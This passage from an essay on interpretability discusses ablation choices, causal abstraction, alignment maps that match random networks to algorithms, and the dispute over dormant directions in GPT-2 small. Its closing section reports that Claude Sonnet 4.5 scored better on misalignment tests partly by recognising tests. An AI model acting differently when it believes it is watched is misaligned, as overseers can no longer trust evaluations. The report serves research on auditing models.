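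Yavuz counted an answer as flipped when the first token of "Simba" scored above that of "Scar". Replacing all 12 neurons flipped the answer to 10 of 11 questions in both Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. Replacing 12 random neurons never flipped an answer. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. Among the questions where replacing the whole group flipped the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip it for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

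Two subsets like these don't have to be rival explanations. Suppose "Scar" leads by 1.5 logits, and replacing the activation of each of four neurons moves the balance towards "Simba" by 1. Replacing any two is then enough to flip the answer, whether we pick the first and second or the third and fourth. A single account covers every pair, because each neuron contributes 1 and the answer flips when the total exceeds 1.5. An explanation in Woodward's sense should describe this kind of pattern. We don't have to choose between the pairs, and it would be wrong to call the first two neurons *the* mechanism.

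Yavuz's data fit this picture fairly well. The summed effects of single neurons, scaled down somewhat, predicted the effects of subsets quite closely. Separate flipping subsets were also more common when the original lead was small. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a lead below 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. He chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this comparison is only suggestive.

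His paper is a single-author preprint. He tested at most 11 questions per model, on models of no more than 1.7 billion parameters. All the subsets come from 12 neurons he had selected for their estimated or measured effects, and he intervened only at the last token of the question. He identified the non-overlapping subsets by comparing scores and didn't check what the models would write. Part of the effect isn't specific to Simba, since activations from an unrelated question also reduced the lead substantially.

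### Zero, average or another sentence?

In a separate experiment, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B questions about capital cities with two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. He selected 12 neurons by the effect of setting them to zero (zero ablation). Zeroing all 12 reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for reworded and new questions, so the neurons seemed important for answering questions about capitals. But when Yavuz gave them the values they take on other capital questions, the lead hardly changed. Their activations are nearly the same for every question, typically differing from their average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53.

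Both results can be correct. Zero ablation compares the network with one in which these neurons are silent, and the answer does depend on their steady signal. Swapping values between questions compares this question with another, and the neurons don't help explain why the answer is Paris rather than Stockholm. Similarly, a radio needs its power supply to play, but the power supply doesn't explain which song is playing. An ablation implies a contrast class even if the researcher never states one.

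Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm we know because a program called Tracr compiled it from written instructions. At each position in a text, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every text. If we set this connection to zero, which is called zero ablation, the model loses that information and fails, so the circuit must include the connection under this test. Filling in the value from another text changes nothing, so under that test the circuit can leave the connection out. An earlier team had graded three automatic methods for finding circuits against the connections that zero ablation requires, and the methods did not match them perfectly. However, the methods themselves used values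 from other texts. When Miller and colleagues graded them against the connections required under that test, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

They make the same point about "Mary". Zero ablation suits the question of why GPT-2 small outputs a name at all, which is close to the user's question, and mean ablation suits the engineer's question.

Other choices affect the score but don't correspond to any recognisable question. Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87% for their circuit. Miller and colleagues found that this score rises if one ablates connections instead of whole heads, falls if one ablates at every position in the sentence, and changes with the number of sentences used to compute the mean activation. Some variants gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

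The result even depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the network's lead is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's lead is 3 and 1. If we average the leads first, the circuit keeps 2/2.25, or 89%. If we calculate a percentage for each sentence first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Arguably, the first method measures the total lead and the second measures the typical sentence, but the second can produce absurd results when the network's own lead is close to zero. For individual sentences in the real data, Miller and colleagues found some values in the tens of thousands of per cent.

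Researchers sometimes have a good reason to prefer one method. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of corrupting a sentence before restoring single parts of the network. One adds random noise to the representation of a key word, and the other swaps the word for a similar one. The two methods identified different heads in the Mary-and-John circuit. They also gave different results for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. The noise results suggested a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak nearly vanished when the researchers swapped words instead.

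Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the network into states that never occurred in training. On normal sentences, the Name Mover Heads gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the right name. With noise, they gave 0.26 and 0.21 to the two names. So noise seems to disturb the mechanism as well as remove information.

They also warn against measuring effects by the probability of the right name. Some heads, called Negative Name Movers, work against the right answer. After a swap of words, the right name has an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring one of these heads can't lower it by more than that, and one such head escaped notice. The difference between two logits has no lower limit. A researcher who missed the head by using probability would still have been asking the original question, but would have answered it badly.

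Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured the combined effect of all these choices. He searched GPT-2 small for Mary-and-John circuits under 15,840 combinations of settings, each taken from published software or research. Only 7,561 of them produced a usable circuit. He summarized each circuit by its rough size and dominant layers. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different summaries 73.2% of the time. The most common summary placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers, and the second most common placed it mainly in the late ones.

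The disagreement is milder than it sounds, because Wang and colleagues' circuit has important heads in both early and late layers, and two analysts might each have found part of it. Circuit size also explains much of the disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, the rate fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of matching sizes. But he found almost no correlation in how the circuits functioned, so they didn't look interchangeable as Makou and colleagues' did. Mahale was also the study's only author, and he tested one model on one task.

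If each combination of settings counted as a separate question, the analysts would never really disagree, but only because each question would cover a single run. Fixing the metric, the most influential of the seven settings Mahale varied, still left 59.4% of pairs in conflict, and fixing all seven would leave no other run to compare. Every circuit would then be the correct answer to a question about what its own run finds. This is Kitcher's relation with one member again, with the software's settings in place of R.

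A setting is part of the question only if it changes which comparison we are making. Replacing an activation with zero makes a different comparison from replacing it with an activation from another sentence. Mahale's random seed only selects which sentences to sample, and the search objective only guides how we look for the circuit, so neither is part of the question. If two analysts agree on the ablation and the metric but find different circuits because their search methods differ, they may have found parts of one redundant mechanism, or at least one of them may have made a mistake. They can't both be right that theirs is the only circuit.

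Méloux and colleagues tried every mapping for each formula they tested and scored each mapping on every pair of inputs. Several still had a perfect IIA, so the multiple explanations aren't the result of an incomplete search or a limited sample of inputs. Choosing between them would require further interventions or a stricter standard than a perfect IIA.

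## A random network matched to an algorithm it never learned

When Méloux and colleagues looked for algorithms in their XOR networks, they required each step of an algorithm to correspond to one or more whole neurons. Many researchers now use looser translations between algorithm and network, because trained networks often spread a single piece of information over many neurons. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any translation is allowed, then under fairly mild assumptions a network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task. In the paper's experiments, language models whose weights were still random also matched an algorithm perfectly.

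### Translating a network's states

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define causal abstraction as a relation between two causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables, so both a neural network and a short algorithm qualify. An intervention replaces some of the rules, in the simplest case with fixed values. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if there is a translation τ of states and a translation ω of interventions such that

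τ(network under i) = algorithm under ω(i)

for every intervention i that ω covers. In other words, we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm.

One of their examples is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether both pairs show the same relation, which they do if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair and compares the results. Geiger and a larger group had earlier studied a neural network that does this task. They couldn't find sets of neurons that represented the two checks, but they found the checks after rotating the space of a layer's activations. A rotation describes a layer by weighted sums of its neurons, much as we earlier described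 a layer of two neurons by their sum and difference.

The rotation is an example of an alignment map. To change one step of the algorithm through an alignment map φ, researchers do the following:

1. They run the network on one input and use φ to translate a layer's activations into new coordinates.
2. They replace the coordinates that stand for the step with the values those coordinates take on another input.
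3. They translate back with the inverse of φ and let the network finish.

Translating back gives a definite result only if φ is reversible. IIA is again the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. Researchers usually find φ by training, adjusting its parameters so that the outputs agree as often as possible. They then measure IIA on examples not used in training.

### OR, AND and a combination that never occurs

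A made-up XOR network with inputs A and B shows what an unrestricted map can do. It has three hidden neurons: p is 1 if A or B is 1, q is 1 if both are, and r copies A. The output is |p − q|, so r doesn't affect it.

| Inputs | p (OR) | q (AND) | r | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The network seems to carry out the algorithm "OR and not AND". To test this, we run it on the inputs 0 and 0 but give q the value it has when both inputs are 1. Now OR is false and AND is true, a combination that no input produces. The algorithm outputs 0 because OR is false, but the network outputs |0 − 1| = 1. It computes whether OR and AND differ, which gives the same answers as the algorithm on all four inputs. If we swap p or q between every ordered pair of inputs, including each input with itself, the network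 and the algorithm disagree in only 2 of the 32 trials, so the IIA is 94%.

We can raise this to 100% without changing the network. Let φ leave every hidden state's coordinates as they are, except that the combination "OR false, AND true" now stands for the hidden state p = 5, q = 5. To keep φ reversible, we give p = 0, q = 1 the coordinates 5 and 5, and r stays the same throughout. If we repeat the failed trial, φ translates the swapped coordinates back into p = 5, q = 5, and the network outputs |5 − 5| = 0, as the algorithm requires.

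The four hidden states that inputs produce keep their OR and AND values. We only chose a new hidden state for the combination that never occurs, knowing that the network would output 0 from there. Any other unused state with that output would have worked. The match is easy to get because this free choice of hidden state keeps the result from contradicting the algorithm. When we tested p and q directly, the weights determined what happened at p = 0, q = 1, so a contradiction was possible.

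The same method matches the network to a different algorithm, "A without B, or B without A". We label the four hidden states by the values of these two steps. Both steps are false for inputs 0, 0 and 1, 1, so we use a spare coordinate to tell those inputs apart. No input makes both steps true, but the algorithm would output 1 if they were, so we pick an unused state with that output, such as p = 7, q = 6. We do the same for every other combination that no input produces.

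### What the theorem assumes

Sutter and colleagues' theorem extends this trick to networks with many layers. They sum it up by saying that any network can match any algorithm, but the formal result is narrower. The algorithm must itself solve the task, and there are five assumptions:

1. The inputs are countable, meaning that we could put them in a numbered list. This holds for texts and digital images.
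2. Every layer gives different hidden states to different inputs.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each output, some hidden state makes the rest of the network score it above all the others, with no ties.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each step can have its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right output for every input.

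The proof also relies on continuity, meaning that a small enough change to a hidden state changes the output scores only slightly. It covers only interventions that insert values that inputs or earlier swaps can produce.

Distinct hidden states matter because no map can recover a distinction that the network has erased. In the XOR network, the output neuron is 0 for both (0, 0) and (1, 1), so no map could recover the value of AND from it. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with random weights keep all inputs distinct with probability 1. They also checked 1,280,000 inputs in a small trained network and found no two with the same hidden state. The requirement that every output be reachable may fail for language models with large vocabularies, because there can be tokens the model is unable to rank first, but this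 seems rare in practice.

The proof constructs φ one layer at a time. Since the inputs are countable, so are the hidden states they produce. There are far more real numbers than hidden states, so φ can give these states new coordinates so that any single coordinate identifies the whole state. If one coordinate represents OR, we can read the value of OR from it because it identifies the input the network received. The spare coordinate carries the same information, so a swap at this layer doesn't destroy what later layers need.

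Swaps then produce combinations of coordinates that no input produces. Each combination determines the values of the algorithm's steps and therefore its output. Some hidden state leads the network to that same output, and by continuity so does every state close enough to it. Uncountably many states therefore lead to that output, and only countably many are already in use. So φ can pair each new combination with a different unused state, from which the network gives the output the algorithm requires. Finally, one extends φ to all remaining states, keeping it reversible, and moves on to the next layer.

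Anyone who builds φ this way must already know what the algorithm outputs for each combination and which hidden states lead the network to that output. So the map itself performs much of the algorithm's computation. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

### Matching untrained models

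Sutter and colleagues compared maps of increasing complexity to see what researchers could learn in practice. The simplest left the neurons as they were. Linear maps worked like the rotation described above. Each non-linear map was a separate, reversible neural network of adjustable size.

A network with three layers of 16 neurons learned the task with two pairs of objects to over 99% accuracy. With linear maps, IIA for the obvious algorithm was high in the early layers and fell in the third. A researcher might conclude that the network checks the two pairs early on and has merged the results by the third layer. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so this pattern disappeared. When the weights were still random, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs, where guessing would give about 50%. Simpler maps reached higher IIA as training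 went on.

The Mary-and-John experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one internal step, which records the order of the names. The usual sentence, in which John gives the drink, has the pattern ABBA, so the algorithm outputs the first name. If Mary gives the drink, the pattern is ABAB and the algorithm outputs the second name. With non-linear maps, models of every size had an IIA of 100% before training. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. The two smaller models could still be aligned with the algorithm after training, though less accurately than before.

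The 410-million-parameter model began to get the names right around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, including at the start. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training, and a linear map came close only in the fully trained model, roughly in line with the model's own accuracy.

The theorem doesn't explain the results for random models, because it assumes that the network solves the task, and random models don't. These results probably arise because IIA scores the network only after a swap, when the inverse of φ has determined the hidden state from which the network continues. Even a random network preserves the sentence in its hidden states, so φ can learn to detect the order of the names and produce a state that leads to the correct name. Without a swap, φ and its inverse cancel out, so the network performs as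 badly as it does without them.

Sutter and colleagues measured IIA on examples they had not used to train the maps, so memorising individual examples can't account for the scores. However, those examples could still contain names that had occurred in training. In a further experiment, none of the test names had occurred in training, and IIA was low. The map had apparently learned something about particular names instead of a general way to read off their order.

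For one algorithm, which copies the first of the four objects and does the rest of the pairs task in a single step, IIA stayed at around 50% with every map. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on 1,000 examples, IIA exceeded 99% on those examples. With 1,280,000 examples, it never got above 55%, even on the training set. They suspect that the reversible network was too small to learn such a complicated map. Geiger and colleagues write that reversible networks could not learn the maps guaranteed by the theorem, but that is true only of this algorithm, not of the others. So training may fail to find a map that exists in theory, and a large non-linear map isn't quite guaranteed to give a high IIA.

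### Kitcher's relation and Sutter's map

Kitcher made an arbitrary truth explain another by defining a relevance relation that held only between those two. The map φ plays a similar role in the theorem. In each case a definition leaves one element unrestricted, so someone who wants a particular result can choose that element to get it.

But Kitcher's two truths can be about anything, whereas the theorem requires a network and an algorithm that give the same outputs. No map in the theorem's sense could match GPT-2 small to an algorithm that always answers "John", because GPT-2 small doesn't always answer "John", and the map doesn't affect its outputs unless something is swapped. The theorem therefore trivialises claims about how a network gets its answers, but not claims about what those answers are.

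A match under a free map also contains true information about interventions. If we set p and q to 5, the XOR network outputs 0, and anyone can check this. OpenAI's release date gives us no such information about why GPT-2 small wrote "Mary". In Woodward's terms, we can use the map to answer some questions about what would happen if things were different. But these questions are about states we picked for the purpose, and the answers don't show which steps take the network from its input to its output.

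The two constructions also need different remedies. A limit on complexity would exclude most of the maps in the theorem, which are enormously complicated, but it wouldn't exclude Kitcher's relation, because that has only one member.

### Does a rock run every program?

Philosophers made a similar argument about computers, which Geiger and colleagues trace to Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992, with an even earlier version by Ian Hinckfuss. They argued against a simple theory that an object implements a program if we can map the object's states to the program's states so that they occur in the right order. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B and A, and a rock warming in the sun reaches 10, 11 and 12 degrees. If we label 10 and 12 degrees "A" and 11 degrees "B", the theory implies that the rock has run the program, and similar labeling would let almost any object implement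 almost any computation.

David Chalmers replied that the states of a real computation have parts, like the cells of a computer's memory. On his account, separate parts of the object must correspond to the parts of the program's state and must affect one another as the program's rules specify. The match must also cover what would have happened if a part had been in a different state. The rock fails because its temperature is a single quantity, and because warming it to 11 degrees by hand wouldn't make it go on to 12.

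Interchange interventions are in the spirit of this reply, since they change one step at a time and check the effects. Geiger and colleagues therefore see the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's, and think it plausibly works against all earlier causal accounts of implementation, including Chalmers's.

Chalmers might answer that the coordinates of an arbitrary map aren't *parts* of the network. In the XOR example, the coordinate for AND is q, except at a few hidden states that we relabelled to get the answer we wanted. Chalmers's answer seems right, but it's hard to turn into a rule. If only whole neurons count as parts, we also exclude the rotation that revealed the two checks in a trained network. If some combinations of neurons count as well, we need to know which ones.

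### Which maps should count?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, advise researchers to state which interventions they allow and which hypotheses they can't tell apart with those interventions. If we allow every map, then under the theorem's assumptions we can't tell apart any two algorithms for a task. The narrower the class of maps, the more an IIA of 100% rules out.

The most common restriction is to linear maps. Suppose a linear map leaves the XOR network's hidden states for 1, 1 and for 1, 0 as they are. If we subtract one from the other, we get

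(1, 1, 1) − (1, 0, 1) = (0, 1, 0)

Linear maps preserve subtraction, so we can no longer choose the hidden state for the combination "OR false, AND true". This combination has to correspond to p = 0, q = 1, where the network outputs 1 and the algorithm outputs 0.

One reason to prefer linear maps doesn't depend on anyone's interests. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before it, so it can use a linear coordinate in one step. But later layers together can decode more complicated encodings, and some networks do store information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks, trained to repeat sequences, in which a vector's direction encodes a symbol and its length encodes the symbol's position. They knew of no non-linear example in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues think there are some, and cite the finding that language models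 arrange the days of the week in a circle. Geiger and colleagues seem to class the same finding as a linear feature with more than one dimension, so part of the disagreement is about what "linear" means.

Linear maps do not exclude every doubtful match either. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, IIA with a linear map was sometimes higher than the network's accuracy, which suggests that even linear maps can learn part of the task. In Méloux and colleagues' XOR networks, several algorithms passed even when their steps could be matched only to whole neurons.

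Researchers could also allow non-linear maps but penalise complex ones. This fits the observation that simpler maps suffice as a network learns its task. Sutter and colleagues doubt that there is a principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy, and researchers who work with probes have argued over the same trade-off without settling it. If each audience sets its own limit on complexity, one could say that a network carries out an algorithm and another could deny it, even though they agree about every experiment. They could avoid this by reporting the IIA at each level of complexity. The result would be a curve instead of a yes or no, but it wouldn't depend on anyone's preferences.

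A random network can serve as a control. Joshi and colleagues warn that, without a precise target, even a well-designed metric may validate structure that is no different from a random baseline. On the Mary-and-John task, the eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA both before and after the model was trained, so its score is no evidence about what the model learned. The linear map's score is some evidence, because it came close to perfect only after training. However, this control can't distinguish between rival algorithms if both match the trained network better than the random one. It also can't show that an algorithm is absent. The fully trained model may well track the order of the names, even though a test with an eight-layer map couldn't show it.

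Geiger and colleagues answer the theorem by appealing to generalisation. They are inclined to accept a minimal definition, under which a network implements an algorithm if there is any map that matches the two. Someone who has the map can, in principle, make the network do whatever the algorithm predicts, and they suggest reading the proof as a recipe for this kind of control. But they think a claim that a network implements an algorithm can be true without explaining much, because a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new circumstances.

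For example, suppose a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces by checking each pair and comparing the results. She should also succeed when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces, as long as she can tell the arrows apart. Geiger and colleagues cite similar evidence from Huang and others, who used linear maps to locate the variables a language model relies on. This helped them predict the model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as a question about prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. By this standard, a map that fails on new names explains very little.

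Geiger and colleagues say that good explanations suit the goals and interests of the people who use them. This sounds like van Fraassen's view, except that the audience chooses only which new cases matter. Whether an explanation predicts those cases correctly depends on the network.

Generalisation is less help with the XOR network, because it has only four possible inputs and we have seen them all. Geiger and colleagues find it hard to imagine what more than their minimal definition we could demand of an explanation of one precisely delimited behaviour, in one system at one time. On that definition, the network that outputs |p − q| implements "OR and not AND" just as much as one that outputs 1 only when p is 1 and q is 0. But this misses a real difference in how the two networks use their neurons. If we set p to 0 and q to 1, the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

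Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar case. One circuit for the pairs task computes the final answer directly from all four objects and has no variable for whether the second pair matches. A suitable map can still match it to the algorithm that checks each pair separately, but to set "the first pair matches" to true, we have to rewire the circuit so that its answer depends on the second pair alone. They acknowledge a strong intuition that this circuit doesn't really carry out the algorithm, and they attribute it to our sense of what makes an explanation good. A simpler reason for the intuition is that setting a variable shows how a circuit responds, but once we have rewired the circuit, we are learning about a different one.

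## An edit that works: is a useful explanation a correct one?

Researchers can get the output they wanted without learning how a network normally produces it, even if they leave its wiring alone and only change its internal values. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this can happen when researchers patch a direction in the activations instead of a whole component. Their concern was distributed alignment search (DAS), the method Geiger's group uses to find suitable rotations. DAS adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the output as an algorithm predicts. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that there was no illusion.

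### Two ways to turn 1 into 5

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network that has one input x, three hidden values and one output:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals the input x, because h₃ carries x to it. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ causally disconnected, since it also equals x but nothing later uses it. They call h₂ dormant, since it is 0 for every input but would change the output if set to another value.

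Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0). The sum h₁ + h₂ is 1 in the first run and 5 in the second, so we add 2 to both h₁ and h₂ to raise the sum to 5, and leave h₃ unchanged. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

| Patch from 5 into 1 along | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
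| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching h₁ or h₂ alone does not change the output. Patching along (1, 1, 0) does, because h₁ differs between the two inputs and h₂ affects the output. Someone who saw only the outputs would have as much reason to say that the network stores x in h₁ + h₂ as in h₃.

Patching h₃ gives the hidden values (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either, so we can't call h₃ the real path and the other one fake on that basis. We can also describe the same network with different variables. Let a = h₁ + h₂ and c = h₂ + h₃ − h₁. Their sum is 2h₂ + h₃, which is the output. In normal runs a equals x and c equals 0, so in this description a carries the input and c is dormant. Patching along (1, 1, 0) changes a from 1 to 5 and leaves c at 0, while patching h₃ leaves a at 1 and raises c from 0 to 4.

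Makelov and colleagues make the same point with a rotation, and say the distinction between faithful and dormant directions is artificial in this example. Their argument therefore depends on real networks, where there may be better reasons to prefer one description over another.

### A layer that GPT-2 small hardly uses

They looked for such a case in the sentences about Mary and John. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, the S-Inhibition Heads mostly signal whether to avoid the first name or the second. The signal reaches the Name Mover Heads through the running total. The MLP in layer 8 (counting from 0) sits between the two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task.

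Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used DAS to find a direction in that MLP. They then patched between sentences that differed only in which name came first. If the patch works, the right name should lose its lead over the wrong one. For comparison, they did the same in the running total just after layer 8. The table gives the average reduction in the lead. A figure above 100% means the wrong name usually had the lead after the patch.

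| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Running total after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the running total, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space have no effect on anything later. Most of the patch's effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions. Replacing all the MLP's activations even increased the lead slightly. In the running total, by contrast, all three patches worked. (No part of the running total is disconnected from everything later, so there the researchers removed the part that the three main Name Mover Heads can't read.)

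The test used new names, places and sentence patterns, so DAS hadn't just memorised particular sentences. But when the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. As with the random networks that matched an algorithm through a flexible alignment map, finding such a direction is not evidence that the layer learned anything about the task.

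Makelov and colleagues expect to find such directions in most MLP layers that sit between two parts of a circuit. The running total carries the signal past the layer, so the layer's neurons vary with the signal along some direction, even if nothing uses that variation. A second direction in the layer can usually shift the running total along the direction that later heads read. Combining the layer's two directions gives a patch that works.

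### Wu and colleagues' reply

Wu and colleagues think that how a network responds to a patch along (1, 1, 0) is a fact about the network, and that interpretability methods should be able to discover such facts. They would regard a well-supported case as "interesting evidence of latent causal structure".

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for an illusion rejects good explanations. In the tiny network, everyone agrees that h₃ is a reasonable place to find x. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. When they patch along (0, 0.4, 0.2) alone, they get an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test h₃ seems to be an illusion too.

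This calculation leaves out a step in which Makelov and colleagues rescale the remaining direction to length 1 before patching. With that step, the hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so h₃ passes the test. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the result worse, but it actually removes the problem. But the direction (1, 1, 0) also passes, because only one direction in this network affects the output, and removing the disconnected part of either h₃ or (1, 1, 0) leaves that direction. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't separate good directions from bad ones here, though not for the reason they give. In GPT-2 small the test is more informative, because the MLP can affect the running total in 768 dimensions.

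They also object to the experiments. The patch in layer 8's MLP made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also distrust measuring a patch's effect as a percentage of the lead. If a model gives one name a probability of 50.5% and the other 49.5%, a patch that changes these to 50.25% and 49.75% halves the lead without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure on the grounds that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components with an effect of this size could together change the answer.

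When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got an IIA of 4% in the MLP and 70% in the running total. They concluded that the MLP's activations carry hardly any information about which name came first. Makelov and colleagues would accept that this describes what the MLP contributes in normal runs. So the two groups disagree about what to call the patch and whether its effect was large enough to matter, but they largely agree about where GPT-2 small keeps track of the names.

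### Does stating the question settle it?

Méloux and colleagues briefly discuss the dispute and say it is resolved once researchers clarify the goals of the explanation. They summarize Wu and colleagues as answering that DAS still meets the goals of prediction and manipulation. The closest Wu and colleagues come to this in their reply is to say that a perfect IIA makes an algorithm a faithful explanation of how the network behaves "under the set of interventions we perform". That is a claim about usefulness only if all we want is a few successful edits.

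We can separate two questions:

- Why does GPT-2 small normally prefer "Mary"?
- How would its preference change if we pushed layer 8's MLP along a certain direction?

Makelov and colleagues want to explain how the network normally operates. Wu and colleagues also want to explain how it responds to edits that create states no input would produce. A dormant path is irrelevant to normal operation, but it is part of the explanation of how the network responds to those edits. Much of the dispute disappears once people specify which of the two they want to explain.

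Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction for steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If adding a direction reliably makes a model refuse requests, we have found a way to control refusals. They say we need more evidence to call that direction the model's own refusal variable, such as evidence that it works on other kinds of text and doesn't change unrelated behaviour.

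But clear questions don't settle every disagreement about how a network normally works. Makelov and colleagues ask whether the MLP in layer 8 takes no part in the task or contains two signals about the names that cancel each other out. In the tiny network, we can write the output as x − x + x. Patching along (1, 1, 0) changes only the first x, so for our two inputs the sum 1 − 1 + 1 becomes 5 − 1 + 1. Patching the whole layer would change all three terms together. Wu and colleagues likewise treat the example as a network that copies its input in two ways.

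In the tiny network, "the path is dormant" and "two signals cancel" describe the same arithmetic, so no experiment could decide between them. For GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues think cancellation is less likely, because it would be odd for strong signals to cancel almost exactly in layer after layer, and because the direction can exist even if the MLP's weights are untrained. They admit that they have no definition of the true explanation, and that using variables that mix the MLP with the running total could make the suspect direction look ordinary. But they argue that attention heads and MLP layers seem to do different jobs, so mixing them would give a more complicated account.

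Part of this question is factual. The researchers call a path dormant if it stays inactive on a given set of inputs. They tested sentences with two names, but some other kind of text might activate the path without anyone's intervention. If so, the network would sometimes use it, and we could find out by running the network on more text. The result would be the same whether or not an engineer who only wants to control the output cared about it.

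### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

This difference matters for claims about where a model stores facts. Makelov and colleagues found directions in the MLP layers of GPT2-XL that made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Again, the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of each direction, and replacing all of an MLP's activations changed almost nothing.

Wu and colleagues object that the researchers fitted each direction to one pair of facts and then tested it on the same pair. Such a patch behaves like an uninteresting algorithm that always returns the answer from the other sentence. They would want a direction that also works for new facts. This is a fair criticism of the experiment as a test of DAS, but it also supports the broader warning that one successful patch doesn't locate a fact.

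ROME, a method that Meng and others published in 2022, permanently edits a fact by slightly changing the weights of one MLP layer. Hase and others found that these edits work whether or not the fact seems to be stored in that layer. Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL, they closely imitated ROME's edits by changing activations along a single direction, and the imitation depended almost entirely on the disconnected part of that direction. ROME can therefore work by opening a path the model didn't use before.

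They don't count this against ROME, since the purpose of editing is to change the model. But a successful edit doesn't show that the layer held the fact to begin with. The edit may be exactly right for someone who wants the model to say "Rome", but it may not help explain how the model came to say "Paris".

### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. When Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025, he no longer expected the field to reverse-engineer whole models. In late 2025 his team explained its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and he summarised it in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). The team now starts from problems relevant to the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for the real goal.

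Its main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by researchers at Anthropic. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had dropped to 0%, but largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When the researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing just two prompts, and it worked at least as well as directions from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite activations as a small number of active features. According to Google DeepMind, the researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model, but they understood enough for their purpose.

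The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It measured how accurately they reconstructed activations for a given number of active features, but found it hard to tell what a better score meant. It learned more by trying to use them. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on these features would handle unfamiliar data better, and this was mostly false. The team now gives sparse autoencoders a lower priority but still thinks they are good at revealing things nobody was looking for.

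The team also warns that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test and still miss every real deception.

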